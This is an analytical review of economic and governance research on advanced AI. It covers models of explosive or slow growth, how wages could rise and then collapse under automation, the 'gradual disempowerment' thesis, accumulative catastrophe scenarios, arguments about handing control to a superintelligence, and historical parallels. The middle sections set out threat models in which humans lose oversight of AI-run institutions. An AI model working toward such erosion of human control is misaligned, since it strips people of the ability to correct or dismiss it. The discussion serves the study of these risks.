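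The same formula can explain why 150 years of automation have not sped up growth. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and σ is 0.5, output grows by about 2% a year indefinitely. Income per person in the United States has grown at about that rate since 1870. For growth to accelerate, machines would have to take over the remaining tasks faster than before.

### The case for explosive growth

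Machines can be produced more quickly than people. If machines could do all the work, the economy could use its output to build more machines, which would produce more output. It could also spend some of that output on research, which would make each machine more productive. Jones and Tonetti cite several works that discuss explosive growth from automating the production of both goods and ideas, including Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) and a survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek.

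Korinek and Suh use a proof from that survey to show that growth could explode before automation is complete. Let *p* be the automated share of production, *q* the automated share of research, and *d* a measure of how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth explodes once

*q* > (1 − *p*) × *d*

Jones and Tonetti use a value equivalent to *d* = 3. At that value, output in the model becomes infinite in finite time once machines do more than 67% of production if all research is automated, or more than 83% if half of research is automated. Korinek and Suh, however, expect shortages of things nobody can make more of, such as minerals, to slow growth eventually.

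The proof also assumes that σ is 1, which removes the bottlenecks. Economists who agree about everything AI will be able to do could therefore still disagree about whether growth will explode. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all work, including science, but finds that growth does not keep accelerating. In his model, the economy's long-run growth rate is the growth rate of computing power multiplied by (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing power grows by 20% a year and β is 2, the economy grows by 30% a year, about ten times the recent world rate.

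Restrepo gets this result because he takes the growth of computing power as given. If a richer economy could build chips faster, or if AI research made them better, computing power would accelerate and an explosion would again be possible. His model leaves out this feedback, so it does not show that the feedback is weak.

### The case for slow growth

Charles Jones, one of the economists who applied the task approach to AI in 2017, has become the best-known defender of a slow acceleration. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate. He calls tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

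Jones and Tonetti estimate what would happen if AI did some of today's work infinitely well while people and machines elsewhere carried on as before. If that work now accounts for a share *s* of national income, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*)) to the power σ/(1 − σ). Their exponent is smaller than Korinek and Suh's because nobody moves to the remaining tasks. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would add about 2% to output if σ is 0.5, and less at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3.

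They also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. The result depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Rise in output if a third of the economy becomes infinitely productive |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 238% |

These gains are one-off and don't include much of what people expect from AI. Workers who lost cognitive jobs would probably find something else to do, and AI scientists might find ways to automate the remaining two-thirds. Jones and Tonetti include the effect on research in a second, dynamic model, where automation produces ideas that lead to more automation.

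They run this model with two sets of numbers. In one, AI continues the past pattern of automation across American business, and growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) concluded in a talk that May that growth could explode, "but slowly". His newer figures put growth in the fast case at 13% by 2040, enough to double output in less than six years.

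In the slower case, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3% of tasks to people forever. People might therefore get little warning from economic statistics about which future they were heading for.

The model's historical numbers are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them in each period, a step they call "heroic". Under their main estimates, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap would be only 0.1 percentage points.

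Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a more basic objection to the model, which assumes that new ideas improve machines at all tasks by a common formula, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back. The model also does not distinguish AI research from other research, so it cannot include the faster loop inside AI companies that Cunningham and colleagues study. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. He admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

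Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts faster growth than even Jones's fast case, reaching at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, agrees with Jones, stressing that AI will not create more land and that organisations and politics take time to change. It also suggests that the largest benefits may be longer and healthier lives, which measures of output would capture poorly. These benefits would matter a great deal to families even if growth stayed at 2%.

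Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is the best-known low one. Jones and Tonetti report that he expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or under 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade. *Bridging Distant Ideas* gives two common reasons for expecting small effects: firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and most evidence of savings comes from tasks that are unusually easy for AI.

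The first reason has weakened since Acemoglu wrote, because AI can do more tasks more reliably, as the MIT study of workplace tasks found. This does not show that firms have reorganised around AI. In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, still placed Acemoglu among the "patient" in the debate over AI and jobs, and Korinek among the "alarmed". The difference between a decade at 0.1 points and one at 0.7 is small compared with the gap between either and Jones's fast case, because neither estimate is about AI that can do nearly everything.

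### How automation can raise wages and then lower them

Output can grow quickly while workers earn less. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people, but it also pushes more workers into those tasks, which lowers what each of them can earn.

This can happen within a single occupation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones says there are now more of them and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so AI that helps with part of the job can make the rest more valuable. Jones thinks automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise its wages, while automating all of them lowers wages, which he expects to happen to Uber drivers.

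Korinek and Suh find the same pattern across the economy. In one of their examples, there are ten units of capital for every unit of labour, tasks are strong complements (σ = 0.2), and the amount of capital stays fixed. Their formulas give these results:

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
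| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this model, wages rise almost sevenfold as machines take over the first 82% of tasks, then lose the whole gain over the next nine percentage points. The first four-fifths of the transition would therefore give a misleading impression that automation is very good for workers. At 91%, labour is no longer scarcer than capital, so some people go back to tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns only as much as the machine that could replace them.

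In reality, high returns would encourage people to build more machines. More machines help workers as long as some tasks need humans, because each of those tasks then supports more production. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. With their chosen numbers, wages grow in the long run if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year, and stagnate at a low level if it shrinks faster. Wages grow fastest when the share shrinks by 9% a year.

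Their simulations cover four possible futures:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
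| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left to people | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. This figure is illustrative, since it follows from assumed values for the productivity of capital, how fast it wears out and how willing people are to save. The collapse in wages is a more general result. If people can do only a limited range of tasks and machines can eventually do all of them, wages fall to the return on capital no matter how much people save.

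A slower transition does not change this endpoint. Taking 20 years instead of five gives workers more time to save, retrain or retire, but later workers end up with the same wage either way. More investment does not prevent the fall in wages either. Korinek and Suh show that if investors could instantly build all the capital they wanted, wages would rise without limit as automation approached 100%, then drop suddenly when machines took over the last task.

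The path of automation matters more if some work always stays human. In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages collapse only because machines take over tasks faster than investment can keep up, so slower automation could prevent the fall. Korinek likewise warns in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may fall during rapid automation even if machines never take over everything. The losses would also be uneven. In a version of the model where workers have different skills, a shrinking group earns ever more, while most earn no more than machines. Highly trained workers lose the most when machines become able to do their jobs.

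Two further changes to the model push wages in opposite directions. If land, minerals or other fixed resources account for 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, because the shortage of these resources limits the gains from investment. If AI also automates research, technology can improve so quickly that wages rise without limit, although workers' share of income still falls. Korinek and Suh think both effects are plausible but do not combine them, so their paper does not show which would be stronger.

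### What workers earn when computers can do everything

Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, is mainly interested in where the economy ends up. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, if it has enough computing power, and that the amount of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which need not.

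Under these assumptions, computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If people alone did an essential task, its output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and automating the task would soon become profitable. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only where their wages are lower than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. Wages therefore stay positive but eventually stop growing.

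The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, shrinks towards zero. If *H* is the computing power needed to replace all human workers and *Q* is the computing power available, the labour share can be at most

*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

Restrepo gives estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. Suppose that replacing one worker takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, and that there are four billion workers. *H* is then 4 × 10²⁶, and computing power would have to grow 400,000-fold before this limit fell to one half. That would take about 50 years at the pace of 1980 to 2007, when computing power grew a thousandfold, or about 11 years if it grew tenfold every two years. The result describes where the labour share ends up, but people could work whole careers before it reaches that level.

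Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up poorer than before AGI, although individual workers could. If the group did become poorer, some workers could leave the AI economy and produce things in the old way, so competition should keep total wages at or above their pre-AGI level.

This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh, whose starting numbers imply that the wage falls by about 64%, from 1.4 units to 0.5. The two papers start from different economies. Restrepo's workers need no machines before AGI, so they can always go back to their old way of life. Korinek and Suh's workers begin with a lot of capital, as workers do today. If they tried to go back, they would have to pay for tools and buildings that AI firms also wanted. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.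 His guarantee is therefore of limited use to someone who works in a modern factory or office.

His account of the transition depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when doing so becomes worth the cost. Workers move gradually to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout, although pay in particular occupations falls at times. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's wages. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do earn a large premium, which they lose once AI can do every task. Both paths lead to the same long-run wages.

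The assumption that AI can do all physical work matters. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies the model and finds that human labour persists if machines can never do some essential physical task, even with unlimited computing power. If computing power is limited, human labour can also persist when such a task can be automated but only with a very large amount of computing power. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, are hard for machines. Jones and Tonetti give more examples of work that people seem likely to keep for several decades, including rewiring an old building and helping an elderly person with dementia through a confused night.

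### What could keep paid work recognisable

People might prefer to get some services from other people. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society keeps human for such reasons "nostalgic", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They assume that society reserves these tasks for people, and show that wages can keep growing if there are enough of them. The model can't determine how many there would be or whether the preference would last. Korinek and Suh suspect that it could weaken if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, or if robots became hard to tell apart from people.

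Restrepo makes nearly the opposite assumption, that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether someone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI that knew them perfectly were available at any hour. In his model, people could still keep a lot of supplementary work, because computing power has better uses elsewhere. Employment would then look familiar, since many adults might still go to work every day and live on their wages, but their pay would not grow as fast as the economy.

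Legal limits on automation could protect wages more directly. Korinek and Suh consider a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible and can control the pace of automation. In their 20-year scenario, the government does nothing for the first 14 years and then holds automation back, so wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually the country gives up almost everything it could have produced. These results assume that the government can enforce the limit, and the model has no foreign rivals who might automate faster.

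Shared ownership of capital would protect incomes but not jobs. In Korinek and Suh's main model, a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, this household still gets richer because it also receives the profits. Real families own very different amounts of capital, and those with little besides their labour would have no such protection. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing what it earns. Neither paper models how a society would come to adopt these proposals. A family living on such payments might be richer than it is today, but it would depend on the government, or whoever controlled the computers, to keep making them.

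## Whether people could lose control of institutions step by step

A government that pays its citizens an income needs some reason to keep doing so. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why governments, markets and cultures serve people, and whether these institutions would continue to if they no longer needed people's work. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over society in small steps, even if AI never made a sudden leap and no AI system tried to seize power.

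### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the observation that societies broadly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees this. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions because institutions need them to work and think. Kulveit and colleagues consider this second influence more important, and easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people in this way.

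In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. A café serves people because they have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to avoid antagonising the police and the army. Ideas last only if people believe them and pass them on. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a culture can become.

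AI could remove these needs. If it can do most kinds of work, including work that has so far required human judgement, institutions will have less reason to serve people. People will also have less power over institutions, since a strike achieves little when AI can do the strikers' jobs. AI could also help institutions that already profit from harming people do so more effectively. Media companies have long tested content to find what keeps people watching, and more capable AI could search for human weaknesses much more efficiently.

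Competition could cause people to lose control of institutions even if nobody wanted that. Suppose firms that let AI make decisions without human review make up a tenth of an industry and grow by 20% a year, while firms that keep human review grow by 5%. The firms without review would make up half of the industry within 17 years and nine-tenths of it after 33, even if no manager changed policy. A law that required every firm to keep human review would remove the advantage. But governments also compete, and a country that slowed its own firms might fall behind the rest.

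### From wages to taxes to political power

The link between work and political power runs partly through taxes. Suppose that a government takes 30% of all income, and that AI makes the economy ten times larger while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 10%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total wages | 60 | 100 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 300 |
| Part of tax revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |

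Workers as a group earn two-thirds more than before, and the government has ten times as much to spend. But a general strike that once threatened at least 60% of the government's revenue now threatens about 10%, as long as the machines keep running.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of what governments do for citizens grew out of governments' dependence on them. Countries that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers built schools and extended political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education because they needed it, and this helped turn both countries into democracies two generations later. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would gain less from educating its people and lose less by taking away their rights.

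The best existing evidence comes from "rentier states", whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and still is one, so strong institutions may survive a windfall if they predate it. Norway's government still needs Norwegians as teachers, nurses and soldiers, though, and a government with sufficiently capable AI might not need people for those jobs.

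AI could also weaken the last check on a government. Governments know that police officers and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would not refuse unless someone designed them to, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began.

Governments could make up for lost wages by taxing AI and giving the money to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then rely on the state for support, which would give the government economic influence over them while they lost their own influence over it. A universal income could therefore worsen people's loss of control even if it solved poverty.

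### How one loss leads to another

People usually expect institutions to keep one another in check, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, but an industry can also use its influence to weaken those checks. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence lawmakers and public attitudes. AI companies could likewise use their profits to win favourable laws and make people more comfortable with handing decisions to AI, which would bring the companies more profits.

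Cultural change might make resistance harder. People could get much of their news, advice and companionship from AI, and AI systems could pass ideas to one another with little human involvement. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and some of those models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it was mostly people who spread it, so the example shows only that a cultural pattern can survive partly because machines reproduce it easily.

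The process could stop at what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than before but have much less say. They compare this with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in their countries. Family life might be entirely recognisable. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

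Absolute disempowerment would be much worse. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities, even in an economy that was rich by standard measures. This would require people to lose their property and public support as well as their wages, because a richer economy can feed everyone with a smaller share of its output. The argument for relative disempowerment is considerably stronger, because it requires only that people's influence grow more slowly than the economy.

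### Harms that build up to a collapse

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes another gradual route to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which many individually minor emissions add up to serious harm.

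Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals hack internet-connected appliances to steal people's identities. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust their governments or one another cannot organise a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

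Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's story, whereas in the account by Kulveit and colleagues they may work better than ever, with less crime and more efficient public services, but no longer answer to people. Fraud, unrest and failing infrastructure would therefore be warning signs of accumulating harms, but people could lose influence without any of them appearing, and rising prosperity could hide the loss. Kasirzadeh's story also does not require AI to replace most human labour, because fairly limited systems could do much of the damage she describes.

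One objection to Kasirzadeh's account is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But those connections also let countries share vaccines and repair equipment. She explains how several familiar problems could combine into a catastrophe, but doesn't establish how likely that is.

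She recommends that regulators in different fields share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. This would suit her scenario well, but it would do less against a loss of influence that no regulator counted as a harm.

### When people would see a reason to stop

OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would let people learn from each step and correct mistakes before the next. This works for harms that people notice while they can still do something about them. In gradual disempowerment, most steps bring a benefit that people notice, such as cheaper services or quicker decisions, and a loss of influence that they may miss. Each step can be a reasonable choice for the people who take it, so they may have less reason to resist than if an AI system suddenly tried to seize power.

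*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies this worry to armed forces, where small decreases in human control might go unnoticed until commanders had already given up their authority. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests why the same might happen in civilian institutions. Once AI allocates resources quickly, human deliberation looks like a wasteful delay, and an institution trying to be efficient will remove it.

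Suppose an official reviews every decision an AI system makes about welfare payments, and changes one in 20. After the system improves, the official changes one in 500. Ending the reviews would save money and make few decisions worse. It would also remove the person who could notice if the system began to apply a rule the public never agreed to.

People can hand a decision to AI without losing control. Someone who follows good medical advice, for example, is more likely to get the result they want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, treats deference as disempowering if it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not really their own. The study links these individual cases to the larger argument about institutions through competition. Teams of people and AI could drive out teams that used only people by working more cheaply,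 even if their work reflected human values less well.

Better measurement might show when to stop a gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws, which could indicate whether people can still understand them. Nobody yet knows what level of any of these measures would be dangerous. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions, but the more money such a rule cost firms, the harder they would try to get around it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

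### Whether ownership and aligned AI would protect people

The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that when wages disappear, the income from AI will go to its human owners. Even if AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. People with money would still decide what was worth producing, including which films and books. On this view, a few people are likely to end up with enormous power, rather than all of humanity losing it.

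David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied with examples from English history in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. English kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. The comparison with aristocrats is imperfect, because an investor today can buy shares in hundreds of companies without having to guess which will succeed. But this would help only if the new companies sold shares to the public and the law kept protecting shareholders. The comparison with kings is closer, because it shows that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

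The Alignment Forum post also suggests a way to avoid dependence on yearly payments. A government could tax AI, give everyone investments, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income, as pensioners with savings do now. This would be safer than an allowance that each new government could cut, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could still change the law and take the investments.

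If the post is right that power would become concentrated, most people would still lose control. The sign given at the start was whether voters or officials can overturn an important decision by AI. By that measure, a country where only a dozen company owners could do so would have changed almost as much as one where nobody could. The post accepts that this might happen without anyone plotting it, if the elite let markets take their course.

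The other main objection is that AI could look after people's interests. If developers solve the alignment problem, everyone might have a loyal, truthful AI adviser that knew far more than they did. It could warn a president or a chief executive that they were on course to lose power. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* doubts that a few dozen powerful people would ignore such a warning, or fail to reach an agreement when AI could help them negotiate. The post guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

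Kulveit and colleagues think society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system did what its designers intended. An AI that faithfully served a company would help it beat its competitors, and one that faithfully served a ministry might help it avoid scrutiny. Their own proposals include AI delegates for ordinary people, so the disagreement is mostly about whether ordinary people would get good delegates, and whether those delegates could restrain competition as well as explain it.

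The post tries to defend the view opposite to its own by describing how institutions might fail. In its scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies and several rival groups of countries. Many customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them unwelcome truths, so companies offer less of the truthful kind. Each country would sign an agreement if it could check the others' AI, but none will let a foreign AI inspect its own systems. Some people see what is happening, but others treat their warnings as a political attack. The post calls this scenario coherent and more convincing than expected, though still unlikely on such a scale.

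Another objection is that a gradual problem can wait, because people will understand it better as it develops and will have more capable AI to help solve it. Waiting is reasonable as long as the people who notice the problem still have the power to act. Research can wait more safely than legal protections, which are easier to win while governments still depend on voters' work.

### Conflict, backlash and abrupt breaks

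Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that these accounts, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that makes things worse but neglect feedback that would slow the process down. He thinks they treat the public as onlookers and leave out much of what people do when technology threatens them. For example, workers fought the introduction of machinery in the 19th century, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier generations were.

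Jedlička expects societies to divide over AI. People whose jobs or investments depended on it might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and those who had lost work or autonomy might oppose them. AI companions and carers could add to the conflict, because some people would grow attached to them while others would feel controlled by them and resist. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union might absorb the loss of jobs better than the United States because it has a stronger tradition of workers' rights and social insurance, and China's government could control both the technology and what people said about it. These differences would make a single worldwide slide into disempowerment unlikely.

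Jedlička adds that the expectation of advanced AI can have large effects before the technology exists. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Belief in a coming superintelligence might instead prevent it, by provoking enough opposition. He uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development. Society could therefore change abruptly while AI itself was still improving smoothly.

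Such a break would be hard to predict, for reasons the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in 1978. In his example, one person in a crowd of 100 will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on, until everyone is rioting. If the second person needs two others rioting instead of one, the riot stops with the first. The two crowds hold almost identical opinions, so a survey could hardly distinguish them. Public anger about AI might likewise build for years without visible effect and then spread very quickly.

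This is a good objection to forecasts of smooth, unopposed decline, but it does not show that people would keep control. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power, and that disempowerment might continue for a long time before being interrupted. Kulveit and colleagues add that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence.

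Resistance could also come too late. Strikes work best while employers still need the strikers, but in Korinek and Suh's example wages keep rising until machines can do 82% of tasks. Workers as a group might therefore have little reason to protest until employers no longer needed them. But some occupations would suffer much earlier, and the Hollywood strike shows that people can act on what they expect to happen. If enough people did so, they could win protections while they still had the power to demand them.

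### Rule by a benevolent AI

Some people who expect humans to lose control do not see it as a disaster. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who saw no alternative to permanent rule by a superintelligence and hoped it would be benevolent. The employee did not prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo found the attitude common in San Francisco, where people call the idea "handover".

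According to Teslo, Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, and suggests asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* supports a similar view, arguing that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. It compares keeping people in charge once much better decision-makers exist to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. Refusing to hand over control could also leave many people to die from war, poverty and disease.

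Teslo answers that people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer chose. It is hard to see what democracy would mean there, or how people would remain useful to one another. Teslo also doubts that anyone could be sure enough of an AI's benevolence to take the risk. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think it would be an enormous loss if humanity could no longer direct its resources, even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level.

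The comparison with a child is incomplete, because parents decide for a ten-year-old partly so that the child can grow up and take over, while a permanent handover would keep every adult in the child's position. People also value some choices because they make them themselves. A couple might accept that an AI could pick better names for their children and still want to choose the names. Many citizens feel the same way about their country's laws, and would rather live with an imperfect law that they could argue about and repeal.

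Some delegation to AI avoids this problem. A country could let AI run its hospitals and courts, follow its advice on almost everything, and keep the power to dismiss it. For that power to be real, people would need enough independent knowledge to judge the AI's work and some way of running the country without it. Both would fade without practice. A permanent handover would immediately give up the power to dismiss the AI, and even a unanimous vote for it would lack the consent of people not yet born.

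## What earlier technological transitions did to everyday life

No country has yet handed its main decisions to machines, so arguments about losing control of institutions rely partly on analogy. Earlier technologies offer firmer evidence on the related question of whether change that looks gradual in national statistics leaves everyday life recognisable. In Britain and the United States, the total hours people worked changed surprisingly little and relatives still brought up children, but where people lived, what they did for a living and who could vote changed almost completely.

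### A new way of life at 1% growth

The Industrial Revolution was slow by the standards of the AI debate, in which Christiano's "slow" takeoff begins at growth of 19% a year. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output grew by about 1% a year in the late eighteenth century and about 2% in the early nineteenth. Because the population was growing too, output per person rose by half a percent a year or less until about 1830.

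Industrialisation changed everyday life in Britain in ways that national income figures alone might not have shown. In the 1760s, women and children spun most of Britain's yarn by hand at home, between other chores. Richard Arkwright opened a water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771, with shifts of about 12 hours, and over the next two generations mills took over nearly all the spinning. As families moved for work, the share of people in England and Wales living in towns rose from about a third in 1801 to just over half in 1851. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, adds that this migration changed the structure of families, and that railway timetables and new kinds of shops changed people's habits.

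Workers waited about 60 years, a whole working life, for wages to start catching up with output. An IMF article (2025) describes the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that real wages stagnated in the early decades of industrialisation even as output per worker rose. Allen called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. By Allen's estimates, output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose 90% and real wages 123%.

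Allen's explanation resembles the race between automation and investment in Korinek and Suh's model. He argues that new machines made capital more valuable, so profits grew faster than wages until owners had reinvested enough to equip the whole workforce. Other historians, including Gregory Clark, think wages rose sooner, so the length of the pause in wage growth is uncertain. The recovery also depended on factories needing people to run the machines, a job that AI might take over.

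### Why electricity took forty years

The economist Paul David studied a similar delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only about 3% of homes had electric light. It took roughly two more decades for electric motors to supply half of factories' power, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

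The delay came mostly from the layout of factories. A steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Owners at first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says this took 40 years and also required new ways of training, hiring and firing workers, and new labour laws. According to David, owners also had little reason to scrap old factories that still made money, and electricity spread first in growing industries that were building new plants anyway.

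Forty years may be too long an estimate for AI. The IMF article says that computers and communications technology raised productivity faster, and by more, than steam did in its early decades, and concludes that societies have become better at using new technologies.

### The four levels over two centuries

These figures show how much changed at each level, and what did not:

| Level | What changed | What stayed |
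|---|---|---|
| Personal life | About a third of British children died before the age of five around 1800, and fewer than 1 in 200 do now | Relatives still bring up most children |
| Use of time | The average American worker's week fell from 53 hours in 1900 to under 38 in 2005 | Americans aged 25 to 54 worked as many hours per person in 2005 as in 1900 |
| Institutions | Farms employed more than a third of American workers in 1900 and under 2% by 2000 | Most households still lived by somebody's work |
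| Human control | About one man in five could vote in England and Wales after the reform of 1832, and every adult could by 1928 | People made the decisions |

The figures on American working hours from 1900 to 2005 come from Ramey and Francis (2009), who combined employment and school attendance records with surveys of how people spend their time. They wanted to test John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that within a century rising productivity would give people so much leisure that their main problem would be how to fill it.

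Americans aged 14 and over, including those without jobs, worked an average of about 29 hours a week in 1900 and 24 in 2005, a decline of about five hours. Keynes seems to have been right if one looks only at people with jobs, whose average week shrank by almost 16 hours, from 53 to just under 38. But the share of the age group with jobs rose from 55% to 64%, mainly because more women did paid work. The whole five-hour decline came from people under 25, who spent most of the time they gained at school, and from people over 54.

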